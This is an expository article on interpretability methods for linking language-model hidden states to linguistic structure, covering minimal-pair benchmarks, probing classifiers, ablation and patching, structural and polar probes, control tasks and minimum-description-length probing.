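# Methods for linking neural network representations to linguistic structure

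## Hidden states, linguistic structures and the question of use

Linguistic interpretability is the study of whether a neural network trained on text contains anything like the structures linguists use to describe sentences, and whether the network relies on them when it produces text. *Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models* (López-Otal, Gracia and colleagues, 2025) reviews 160 works in this area. Developers train a language model to predict words in very large collections of text. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the model without any instruction about nouns, subjects or clauses, yet the finished model writes grammatical sentences. It may have developed internal counterparts of grammatical categories, or it may have learned only which words tend to occur together, as the critics who coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" hold. Researchers can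 rarely decide between these explanations from output alone, so they have developed methods for examining the model's internal workings.

### From a sentence to a prediction

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Almost all current models are transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation for models that read from left to right.

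The model first looks up a vector, that is, a list of numbers, for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer does two things. Its attention heads move information between tokens: for each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, and adds a weighted mixture of their transformed vectors to the vector at that position. A feed-forward network (often "MLP") then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither step overwrites what was there. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector after layer ℓ is

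h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is called the residual stream. Its value for a token after a given layer is that token's hidden state, or representation, at that layer. After the final layer, the model multiplies the last token's hidden state by a matrix to get one score per vocabulary entry. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one.

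The model analysed in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers, and each hidden state is a vector of 4,096 numbers. If each word is one token, the fragment "The keys to the cabinet" produces 160 hidden states, one per token per layer, or about 655,000 numbers. Each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so only the last can draw on the whole fragment. The model therefore predicts the verb from the hidden state at "cabinet", a singular noun, and any information about the plural "keys" that affects the prediction must first reach that position.

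The older experiments also often use two other designs, BERT and the LSTM. BERT is a transformer that predicts a masked word using the words on both sides of it. Its standard version has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. An LSTM is a recurrent network that reads one word at a time and updates a single hidden state as it goes.

A unit is one of the numbers in a hidden state. A direction is a weighted combination of units, and it can show a property that no single unit shows. If two plural nouns give a pair of units the values (5, 3) and (2, 0), and two singular nouns give (3, 5) and (0, 2), neither unit separates plural from singular, but the first minus the second is +2 for every plural and −2 for every singular. A subspace is a set of directions taken together, for properties that need more than one. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*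 that a researcher can check every unit, but there are infinitely many directions, so finding the right one usually means training an extra tool on top of the model.

### Linguistic structures and minimal pairs

Six kinds of linguistic property come up repeatedly in this research.

| Property | What it records | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech | The grammatical class of a word | In "The keys are here", "keys" is a noun and "are" a verb |
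| Dependency tree | A labelled link from each word to the word it depends on | In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", a subject link joins "keys" to "are" |
| Subject-verb agreement | The match in number between a verb and its subject | "These casseroles disgust Kayla", not "disgusts" |
| Filler-gap dependency | The link between a displaced phrase and the empty place where it belongs | In "Brett knew what many waiters find", "what" is the object of "find" |
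| Semantic role | The part a participant plays in an event | The rice undergoes the burning both in "The cook burned the rice" and in "The rice burned" |
| Coreference | Which expressions refer to the same thing | In "Carlos said that Lori helped him", "him" can be Carlos but not Lori |

The examples about casseroles, waiters and Carlos come from *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark made of minimal pairs. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one linguistic respect. In BLiMP, one sentence is always acceptable and the other is not, as in "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". The benchmark has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, grouped under 12 phenomena. A program generated the pairs by filling linguist-written grammar templates with words from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. The test needs no extra training. A model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable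 sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

Individual human judges agreed with the labels 88.6% of the time, and the majority vote of 20 judges agreed 96.4% of the time. GPT-2, the strongest model in the original comparison and now several generations old, scored 81.5%. A model that only counted sequences of five words still reached 61.2%, so some of the contrasts can be solved with purely local statistics. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises the templates for producing sentences with little structural variety and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues had already answered the criticism about meaning by pointing out that both members of a pair are equally implausible, so the difference in probability still reflects the grammar. The lack of variety is harder to answer, because a model could do well on a template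 without handling the phenomenon in general.

Minimal pairs have a second use, which is more important for work on hidden states. When two inputs differ only in the grammatical number of one noun, any difference between their hidden states is related to number.

### The keys to the cabinet

The standard example is "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", from *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016). The verb agrees with "keys", its subject in the dependency tree, not the nearer noun "cabinet". Linzen and colleagues call an intervening noun of the opposite number an attractor. A model that always made the verb agree with the most recent noun would write "is" here, and would fail whenever the last noun before the verb was an attractor.

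Such sentences are rare, so we can learn little from overall accuracy. *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) reports that 95% of agreement cases in Wikipedia text have no attractor, and only 0.25% have three or more. Linzen and colleagues trained a small LSTM to predict the number of the coming verb from the words before it. Its overall error rate was 0.83%. When the last intervening noun was an attractor, the rate rose to 6.5% for singular subjects and 5.4% for plural ones, and with four attractors it reached 17.6%. A comparison network that received only the nouns, in order, had an error rate of 4.2% overall but 46.4% when the last intervening noun was an attractor. The gap between the two networks on these harder cases suggests that the full one had learned something about structure, but doesn't show what it learned or where in the network that information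 is.

Suppose a transformer assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". Researchers can test whether the subject's number (singular or plural) can be read from a hidden state, such as the one at "cabinet" in layer 10. They use a probe, a classifier trained on hidden states while the model stays fixed. If the probe succeeds, the state encodes number relative to that kind of classifier, since a simple classifier may be unable to recover a property that a complicated one can.

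Whether changing that information changes the verb is a separate question. In a technique called patching, a researcher copies in the corresponding value from a run on "The key to the cabinet". If the model's preference then flips to "is", this is evidence that the model uses what was in the state. Here, "use" means that the information plays a causal role in the model's own computation on ordinary inputs.

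Another question is whether agreement is modular, meaning that a separable part of the network handles it and damage to that part would disrupt agreement but leave, say, coreference intact. Evidence that a model uses grammatical number does not settle this, because the components it uses could also serve many other functions.

### Present but unread

The fact that a hidden state encodes the plural does not show that the model uses it. After the attention step of the last layer, no information moves between positions, so the final hidden state at "keys" affects only the prediction of the next word, "to". A probe might well recover "plural" from that state without error, but overwriting it could not affect the verb, because no remaining computation carries it to the position where the model predicts the verb.

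The same thing can happen in the middle of a network. Suppose a hidden state has two units (a, b), where b is 1 for plural and 0 for singular, and everything downstream depends only on a. A probe that reads b is always right, but changing b has no effect on the output. The same can happen in real hidden states, which have thousands of units, though the unused direction need not line up with any one of them. Because layers add to the residual stream, information also tends to stay there until something cancels it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe "leftover" information from earlier processing in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

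Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, found that BERT still encodes number at the subject noun's position in layers where verb agreement no longer depends on it there. A linear probe could read a noun's number almost perfectly in all 12 layers, but removing the linearly readable number information from the subject noun impaired BERT's choice of verb form only in the first eight. By the ninth layer, the information had probably passed to the verb's position, where erasing it did impair agreement in the late layers.

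A network can even encode a property that is useless for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences with singular subjects so that subject number could not help. Probes on one such model still distinguished singular from plural subjects with 78.9% accuracy, compared with 81.5% for a model trained on ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors used to initialize the model.

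Lasri and colleagues argue that a model cannot use information that its states do not encode. This is true of information that some method could recover, but a particular probe may miss it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in a transformer that counts objects in images, patching certain middle-layer states flips the prediction, although probes recover little about the count from them. These states may carry an intermediate signal that later layers use to compute the count. A low probe score is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use a state.

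### Correlational and causal evidence

A probe result is correlational evidence that hidden states vary with a linguistic property across a set of sentences. Causal evidence requires an intervention, in which the researcher changes something inside the model, holds the input fixed and observes the output. Mueller and colleagues base this on the philosopher David Lewis's account of causal dependence, in which E depends on C if E would occur with C and would not occur without it. In our sentence, the preference for "are" depends on some internal value if replacing that value with a different one would make the preference disappear.

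Ablation is the simplest such intervention. The researcher switches off one part of the network, runs the network on the same inputs and measures how much worse it performs. The rest of the network still needs a value in place of the missing output. Zero ablation uses zero, while mean ablation uses the part's average output over a set of inputs.

The choice of replacement value can strongly affect the damage that an ablation measures. If a unit takes the value 6 after singular subjects and 8 after plural ones, its mean over a balanced set is 7, which carries no information about number and is close to what later layers normally receive. Zero also carries no information about number, but it is far from the values later layers normally receive, and the model may fail for that reason alone. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information "deletion"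 and the harm done by the substitute value "spoofing". To separate the two, they searched for the constant that harms the model's performance least. They tested this on unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go shopping together and Mary then hands an apple to someone. The sentence stops just before the recipient's name, and GPT-2 should complete it with "John", because "Mary" has already occurred twice. For the median component, the best constant caused 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By their reasoning, most of the damage measured by the two standard methods was due to spoofing.

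Mean ablation removes only what varies across the chosen inputs and keeps what they have in common, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains. This can be useful because it leaves general language processing in place while the researcher studies one contrast. But what the ablation removes then depends on the choice of inputs. If every sentence in the set has a plural subject, the average of our imaginary unit is 8, and replacing the unit's value with that average preserves the plural information.

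An ablation that has no effect also does not prove that the ablated part was unused. The same information may exist elsewhere in the network, and Mueller and colleagues note that when researchers ablate one attention head, others sometimes compensate.

### Why it matters for claims about knowledge

Whether a model knows that "keys" is plural depends partly on what "knowing" means, but some conditions are widely accepted. On Harding's 2023 account, discussed in *Representation in large language models* (2025), a pattern of activity represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern could in principle get the property wrong. The 2025 paper rejects the last condition but keeps conditions similar to the other two. On either view, a successful probe is not enough. Number might be readable from the hidden states only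 as a by-product of word statistics, with no effect on the verb, so a successful probe is compatible with the view that language models are stochastic parrots. Evidence that changing the encoded number changes the verb is much harder to dismiss. Even then, finding a mechanism does not show that it implements a general rule, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this gap as a critical challenge for the field.

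## Reading linguistic structure with probing classifiers, from 2016

The procedure for training and testing a probe has changed little since 2016:

1. Freeze a trained model, so that the experiment cannot alter its weights.
2. Run sentences through the model and save each word's hidden state at every layer. If the model splits a word into several tokens, average their states.
3. Attach a label to each saved state, usually from text that linguists have already annotated.
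4. Train the probe to predict the label from the hidden state.
5. Measure the probe's accuracy on sentences outside its training set.
6. Repeat for each layer, and compare the scores with a baseline such as always guessing the most common label.

The simplest probe is linear. For grammatical number, it computes w·h + b, where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights and b is a constant, and it classifies the word as plural if the result is positive. Subtracting one unit from the other in the earlier pair, which gave +2 for plurals and −2 for singulars, is a linear probe with weights 1 and −1. For a real model, training has to find several hundred or several thousand weights.

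Belinkov, in *Probing Classifiers*, states the set-up formally. The original model f maps an input x to an output ŷ, and its developers trained it on a dataset D_O. Its representation of x at layer l is f_l(x). A probe g maps that representation to a predicted property ẑ:

g : f_l(x) → ẑ

A separate dataset D_P pairs inputs with the correct values of z. The experiment's result is PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P), for example an accuracy of 87.8%. This result depends on the probe g and both datasets, not only on the model f. In information-theoretic terms, training g estimates the mutual information I(z; h), which is how much knowing the hidden state h reduces uncertainty about z.

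### Early probes of words and sentences

Belinkov traces the idea of probing classifiers to work from 2015 on fixed word vectors. In 2016 Shi, Padhi and Knight applied it to the hidden states of a recurrent translation network. Unlike some older translation systems, the network had no built-in grammatical components, so they wanted to know what syntax it had learned and how much. Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, froze the encoder of such a network and trained a classifier to predict parts of speech and word-form features from its states. They treated the classifier's accuracy as a measure of the representation's quality.

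In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) compared two ways of representing a whole sentence as a vector, a plain average of its word vectors and the final state of an LSTM they had trained to compress and reproduce sentences. They trained classifiers to predict a sentence's length from its vector, as well as whether a given word occurred in the sentence and which of two words came first. They used 150,000 Wikipedia sentences for training and 25,000 for testing.

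The LSTM vectors reached 91% accuracy on word order at the largest size. The averaged word vectors reached 70%, against 50% for guessing, although an average is the same whatever order the words come in. This is probably because the classifier also received the vectors of the two words. Some English words usually precede others, so it could often guess the order from those two vectors alone.

The length result has a different explanation. The averaged vectors reflect sentence length because of how averages work, not because a network learned to record it. The classifier had to choose among eight ranges of length, and always choosing the most common one gave 20.1% accuracy. The classifier reached 82% to 87% with the LSTM vectors and 45% to 65% with the averages. Replacing every word with a random one lowered the averages' score only slightly, so particular words were not the main cue. Adi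 and colleagues found that the average vector gets shorter as the sentence gets longer. If word vectors point in unrelated directions, an average of four is about half as long as a single vector, and an average of sixteen is about a quarter as long.

*What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) widened the approach to ten tasks and tested three kinds of encoder trained in eight ways. The tasks included predicting the tense of the main clause and the depth of the sentence's parse tree.

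Belinkov's review finds that researchers interpreted a good probe score in several ways, often without precise definitions. Some papers took it to show that a representation was good. Conneau and colleagues wrote that a successful classifier meant the encoder was storing "readable" tense information. Others used the word "extractable". Adi and colleagues assumed that if a probe failed, the property was not encoded, or at least not in a way that was useful given how people were likely to use the vector. In 2018, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema went beyond what a probe can read, suggesting that a linear probe would tend to find features that the network itself uses, whereas a more complex one might infer features that the network does not use.

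### Links between words, and the order of layers

A part of speech belongs to one word, but a semantic role or a coreference link connects two stretches of text. Edge probing adapts the method to such links. In "The cook burned the rice", the researcher marks "burned" and "the rice", gives the probe the hidden states for both, and trains it to name the role of "the rice". *CxGBERT* (2020) describes edge-probing tasks as covering syntactic and semantic structure, both local and long-range. Because the annotation already supplies the pair, a high score shows that the hidden states help to label a link, but not that anyone could find the link from them.

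Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, used edge probing to study where in BERT each kind of information becomes available. They measured this in two ways. In one, the probe received a weighted mixture of all layers, and the learned weights showed which layers it used most. In the other, they added layers one at a time from the bottom and recorded how much each addition improved the score. Both gave a similar order: parts of speech, syntactic structure, semantic roles, then coreference. The title refers to older language-processing software, which ran separate programs in roughly this order.

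The order is an average over many sentences. On individual examples, Tenney, Das and Pavlick found that BERT could determine linguistic features in a different order, for instance by using information about who did what to decide an ambiguous word's part of speech. They concluded that language models can represent the kinds of syntactic and semantic abstraction that linguists had long thought necessary. However, a probe can succeed at a layer where the model does not rely on the information, as Lasri and colleagues found for grammatical number.

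### Holmes and the comparison of many models

By 2023 there were many probing studies, but they were hard to compare. In *Holmes*, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues reviewed 274 studies published between 2015 and August 2023. These covered 289 tasks and 161 models, yet only three models had results on more than a fifth of the tasks. Holmes is a benchmark meant to fill these gaps by applying linear probes to a model's last layer on 208 English datasets, grouped under word structure, syntax, word meaning, reasoning and discourse.

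Waldis and colleagues used probes to test 59 models, now several generations old. The probes' scores varied by only 0.02 on average over five runs and were well above those for randomly assigned labels, a check known as a control task. Scores were higher for word structure and syntax than for meaning, reasoning and discourse. Larger models generally did better.

The biggest surprise was the effect of architecture. Among models of up to 220 million parameters, those that read in both directions, like BERT, won 52% of their comparisons with other models, while left-to-right models won 21%. On the parts of speech of very common words, even a left-to-right model with 70 billion parameters did not match BERT's accuracy. Waldis and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that a left-to-right model's state for a word cannot draw on later words. The information may be missing at that word's position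 but present one word later, so the gap is weak evidence that these models encode less grammar.

Waldis and colleagues also compared models before and after instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. On average, the share of comparisons won rose by 10% for word structure and 5% for syntax, but fell by 3% for word meaning. They concluded that tuned models get better at "mimicking language than understanding it". That conclusion seems too strong to me, because the evidence is only modest changes in what a linear probe can recover from one layer.

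### The structural probe

Labels for single words or chosen pairs do not show whether hidden states contain the sentence's whole tree. To test this, Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a linear map after which the distances between hidden states match the distances between words in the tree. The distance between two words in a tree is the number of links on the path between them. These distances determine the tree, because every pair of words at distance 1 has a direct link.

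In "The keys work", "The" depends on "keys" and "keys" depends on "work". The tree distances are therefore 1 between "The" and "keys", 1 between "keys" and "work", and 2 between "The" and "work". Suppose each hidden state has three numbers, and the third has nothing to do with syntax:

| Word | Hidden state | After the map B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The | (1, 0, 2) | (1, 0) |
| keys | (0, 0, 5) | (0, 0) |
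| work | (0, 1, 2) | (0, 1) |

The squared distance between two vectors is the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding entries. For the original states, it is 10 between "The" and "keys", 10 between "keys" and "work", and only 2 between "The" and "work", so the two words without a direct link look closest. The map B drops the third number, which changes the squared distances to 1, 1 and 2, the same as in the tree.

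In general, B is a matrix with k rows and m columns, where m is the length of the hidden state and k is the number of dimensions after the map. The predicted tree distance between words i and j is

d_B(h_i, h_j)² = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

Training chooses the B that minimises the total error over all annotated sentences s:

Σ_s (1/|s|²) Σ_{i,j} | d_tree(w_i, w_j) − d_B(h_i, h_j)² |

Here |s| is the number of words in the sentence, and dividing by |s|² keeps long sentences from dominating the loss. In the example the error is zero. If B had mapped "work" to (0, 2), its squared distances to "keys" and "The" would be 4 and 5, each too large by 3. The inner sum counts every pair twice, so this sentence would add 12/9, or about 1.33, to the loss. All sentences share the same B.

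Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked considerably better than plain ones but did not establish why. Geometry helps explain the difference. If each link in a tree is a step of length 1, perpendicular to all the others, then by Pythagoras the squared distance between two words n links apart is exactly n. Any tree can be represented this way, given enough dimensions. Plain distances can't exactly represent even a word with three dependents, because the dependents would all have to be at distance 1 from the word and 2 from one another, which is impossible in Euclidean space.

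The researcher turns predicted distances back into a tree by computing the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words at the lowest total distance. For "The keys work", it joins "The" to "keys" and "keys" to "work". The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the share of links in the annotated tree that appear in the predicted one, ignoring their direction and type. The example scores 100% after the map. The original hidden states would score 50%, because their spanning tree contains the false link between "The" and "work". The example would still score 100% with "work" badly placed at (0, 2), because the spanning tree depends only on which distances are smaller than others.

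Hewitt and Manning tested BERT and ELMo, an older LSTM-based model, on newspaper text from the Penn Treebank. A companion probe predicted each word's depth, the number of links between it and the root, from the squared length of its mapped vector. The deeper word in each link is the dependent, so depth gives the link's direction.

| What the probe received | UUAS | Root correctly identified |
| --- | --- | --- |
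| No model: each word linked to the next | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| ELMo word vectors without context | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| The same vectors averaged over the sentence, nearby words weighted more | 51.7% | 54.3% |
| The same vectors passed through an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 88.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 90.1% |

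The untrained recurrent layer is the most informative baseline. It has the same capacity as ELMo's first layer, and even without training it lets the probe recover almost 60% of the links. Most of its advantage over a simple chain came from small departures from word order. The 17-point gap between this baseline and ELMo is therefore a better measure of what training added than ELMo's full score of 77%.

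Accuracy also stopped improving once the map had k = 64 or 128 dimensions, although the hidden states had 768 or 1,024. The best layers of BERT were the middle ones, which is a reason for caution about benchmarks such as Holmes that examine only the last layer.

Hewitt and Manning took this as evidence that "entire syntax trees are embedded implicitly in deep models' vector geometry". Their reviewers pointed out that one could simply train a probe to predict which word each word depends on. Hewitt and Manning agreed that a deep network used as a probe would almost certainly parse better, but replied that they were testing a deliberately strict hypothesis, in which the distance between every pair of words is a global property of the space. In the blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt added that a probe can show only whether a model encodes a phenomenon in a form the probe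 can extract, not whether the model has learned it.

The post returns to subject-verb agreement. In the tree for "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", "keys" is closer to the verb than "cabinet" is, so a model that tracked tree distance could pick the right noun. Hewitt applied the probe to four sentences with increasing numbers of nouns between the subject and verb, all differing from the subject in number. The predicted trees contained errors, such as attaching "the" to a verb, but the subject and verb stayed close. They also stayed close in a sentence with the wrong verb form, so BERT may not just have been matching words of the same number. These few examples show only that the geometry could support agreement.

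### Adding the type and direction of a link

The structural probe's distances are the same in both directions, so they cannot distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat". Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, proposed that the missing information lies in the direction from one word's vector to the other's. Like the structural probe, their polar probe learns one linear map. It is trained to make squared distance match tree distance, and to make links of the same type point the same way and links of different types perpendicular.

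The coordinates for "The keys work" already satisfy both. Subtracting each dependent from the word it depends on gives (0, 1) for the subject link ("work" minus "keys") and (−1, 0) for the determiner link ("keys" minus "The"), and these two vectors are perpendicular.

The training loss adds an angular term to the structural probe's loss:

L = L_distance + λ · L_angle

L_angle is the average, over pairs of links, of (cosine − target)². The cosine is 1 for two links that point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The target is 1 if the two links have the same type and 0 otherwise. In the experiments λ was 10. After training, the researchers average the links of each type to get a prototype. To classify a new link, they choose the prototype whose cosine with it is furthest from zero, and the sign of that cosine shows which word is the head. Subtracting in the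 wrong order gives "keys" minus "work", or (0, −1), whose cosine with the subject prototype is −1. The link is still classified as a subject link, but with the second word as the head.

The two goals can conflict. The phrase "my sister's friend's car" has two possessive links in a row. If both are the same vector of length 1, the squared distance from "car" to "sister" is 4, but the tree distance is 2. In practice, the conflict seems to matter little, since the polar probe matched the structural probe's UUAS.

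Diego-Simón and colleagues trained the polar probe on about 11,800 annotated English sentences from the web. For link types, they reported the AUC, which is the chance that two links of the same type are better aligned than two links of different types. In the 16th layer, the polar probe reached 95%, the structural probe 74%, and the hidden states without any map 80%. On a randomly initialised model, the polar probe scored 50%, which is chance level. The stricter labelled attachment score counts a link only if its words, type and direction are all correct. On this score, BERT-large reached 70.2%, Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters 62.9%, and Mistral 7B 60.6%.

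To explain the 80% for unmapped hidden states, Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the states of nouns, verbs and other word classes form clusters, which helps to identify links even without the probe's mapping. A determiner link nearly always joins a determiner to a noun, so its direction may partly reflect the two parts of speech. Subject and object links are a better test because both usually join a noun to a verb. The probe did separate these two types. In 100 constructed sentences, it also placed the words of the main clause in almost the same positions whether or not other clauses were nested inside it.

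They concluded that language models spontaneously learn a geometry that explicitly represents the main symbolic structures of linguistic theory. But they trained the probe on annotated trees, so it could only detect structures that linguists had already described, and all the data was in English.

### From sentence structure to described situations

The meaning of a text includes relations that syntax trees do not contain. From "The ball is left of the plane. The ball is below the shirt", a reader can work out where the plane is relative to the shirt, although neither sentence says so. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether distance and direction also encode relations of this kind.

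They generated descriptions in five domains: the order of numerical variables, spatial layouts, people who help or follow one another, family trees and metro maps. Each description listed its relations in random order and often reversed their wording, so that "James is the dad of Joseph" might appear as "Joseph is the son of James". Related names still tend to occur near each other. To remove that cue, the researchers ended each description with a list of all the names in a fixed order and probed the hidden states in that list. The training set for each domain had 30 structures with 20 descriptions each, and the test set had 50 new structures.

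In a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, the best results came from layers 12 to 15. The rank correlation between predicted and true distances was about 0.80, and for relation types it was about 0.50 to 0.70 (0 means no relationship). Probes on the same architecture with random weights scored close to 0 in every layer and domain. In another family of models, scores rose with size from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, while untrained models of the same sizes stayed near chance. The random-weight results show that the probe cannot build these structures from just any large enough set of vectors.

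Some of the success has simpler explanations. Family trees had high type scores even in early layers, probably because first names reveal gender, which helps separate "mother of" from "father of". Using new names lowered scores substantially, though they remained well above chance, and rewording the relations lowered them less. Larger structures were harder. Adding just two entities cut the type score by more than half for metro maps and for people who help or follow one another.

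Diego-Simón and colleagues then tested whether any of this affects the model's answers. Across 500 structures, they asked the model questions such as which variable is immediately greater than y. When the probe made larger errors about relation types, the model gave the correct answer a lower score. Errors about distance showed no such correlation, so there is less behavioural evidence that the model uses distance, the part of the code carried over from the structural probe.

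Their steering test was an intervention. Each relation type has a prototype p in the probe's space, and the researchers translated it back into the model's space with the pseudoinverse of B, written B†. They then changed the hidden state of the correct answer's token:

h ← h ± α · B†p

The number α sets the strength. In the middle layers, adding the vector raised the probability of the correct answer and subtracting it lowered it. This shows that the directions can influence the model's output, but not that the model uses them on ordinary inputs. The test compared adding the vector with subtracting it, and measured only the probability of the correct answer. A more demanding test would change "left of" to "right of" inside the model and check whether the model then gives the correct answer for the altered layout.

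## What a probe's accuracy does and does not show, from 2018

A probe is a trained classifier, so when it labels the part of speech of 97% of words correctly, some of that accuracy comes from the hidden states and some from what the probe learned from its annotated examples. Since 2018, researchers have developed several ways to separate the two contributions. Even separating them perfectly would not show whether the model uses the information the probe extracts.

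### Untrained networks and random labels

If a probe's accuracy reflects what the model learned, it should fall sharply when the model has learned nothing. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, tested this with LSTMs. They trained some to predict words and others on tasks such as translation, and left one with its random starting weights. They then trained probes to predict parts of speech from each network, using all of the annotated sentences, 10% of them or 1%. These are the accuracies for the first LSTM layer:

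| Probe's training data | Each word's most frequent tag | Untrained LSTM | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 89.9% | 93.7% | 96.7% |
| 10% | 88.6% | 90.5% | 96.0% |
| 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |

With all the training data, the untrained network came within 3 points of the language model. Even random weights mix information about neighbouring words into each hidden state, and a probe with tens of thousands of training sentences can memorise which tag goes with which combination of words. With 1% of the sentences, the training data contains far fewer combinations, and the untrained network did worse than giving each word its most frequent tag.

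To check this explanation, Zhang and Bowman trained classifiers to identify a neighbouring word from a hidden state. The untrained network did better at this than any trained one, so the trained networks' advantage on parts of speech can't come from a better record of nearby words.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the trained model and changed the labels instead. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, so that every occurrence of "cabinet" might count as an adverb. The tags follow no grammatical pattern, so a probe can learn this control task only by memorising the tag of each word. The probe's selectivity is the difference between its two scores:

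selectivity = accuracy on the linguistic task − accuracy on the control task

On the first layer of ELMo, three probes had almost the same accuracy but very different selectivity:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

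The large hidden layer added 0.1 points on real tags and more than 20 on random ones. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, did not reliably help. The problem was worse for dependency links, where the control task attached every occurrence of a word to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 92.3% on the real links and 93.0% on these arbitrary ones.

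Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to recover from the first layer, and that the probe uses it as a shortcut to the tag. The probe was only 0.3 points more accurate on ELMo's second layer than on an untrained layer (96.6% against 96.3%), but almost 11 points more selective.

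But if a probe's control score, its accuracy on random tags, depends on how easily it can recognise words, the score measures the hidden states as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem with a probe that works by prompting the model itself. The probe scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones, which made it the least selective in the comparison, although other tests had indicated the opposite. It is also unclear whether memorising should count against a probe at all, since knowing a language includes knowing thousands of individual words.

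Belinkov adds that random word labels suit properties of words, but that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. The control has to match the shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addressed the concern that probes might only detect a state's position in the chain of reasoning. One control gave each position a random label, and another shuffled the true labels within each position. All 50 main probes outperformed the shuffled version.

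### The effort behind a score

Zhang and Bowman had to shrink the training set, and Hewitt and Liang had to shrink the probe, before they saw clear differences. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring the effort directly. In their set-up, Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels. The description length is the number of bits she needs to send them to Bob. One way of sending them, the online code, works like this:

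1. Alice sends a small first block of labels without any compression. With K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits.
2. Alice and Bob train identical probes on all the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until Bob has every label.

The total length is

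L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_{i=1}^{S−1} log₂ p_{θᵢ}(y_{tᵢ+1 : tᵢ₊₁} | x_{tᵢ+1 : tᵢ₊₁})

Here x stands for the hidden states and y for the labels. S is the number of blocks, tᵢ is the number of labels Bob has after block i, and θᵢ is the probe trained on those labels.

Suppose the labels are "singular" or "plural" for eight nouns, split into blocks of two, two and four. The first two labels take 1 bit each to encode. If the probe trained on them can still only guess, the next two also take 1 bit each. If the probe trained on the first four labels then gives each remaining correct label a probability of 0.9, the last four take about 0.6 bits together, and the total is 4.6 bits. If that probability is 0.6 instead, the last four take about 2.9 bits and the total is 6.9. Two sets of hidden states might support equally accurate probes after training on all eight nouns, but the code would still be shorter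 for the set that makes grammatical number easier to learn.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo. At layer 0, which holds word vectors without context, the probe scored 93.7% on real tags and 96.3% on random ones, so accuracy alone would suggest that the layer encoded random tags better. But the online code was shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones. At layer 1, the lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits.

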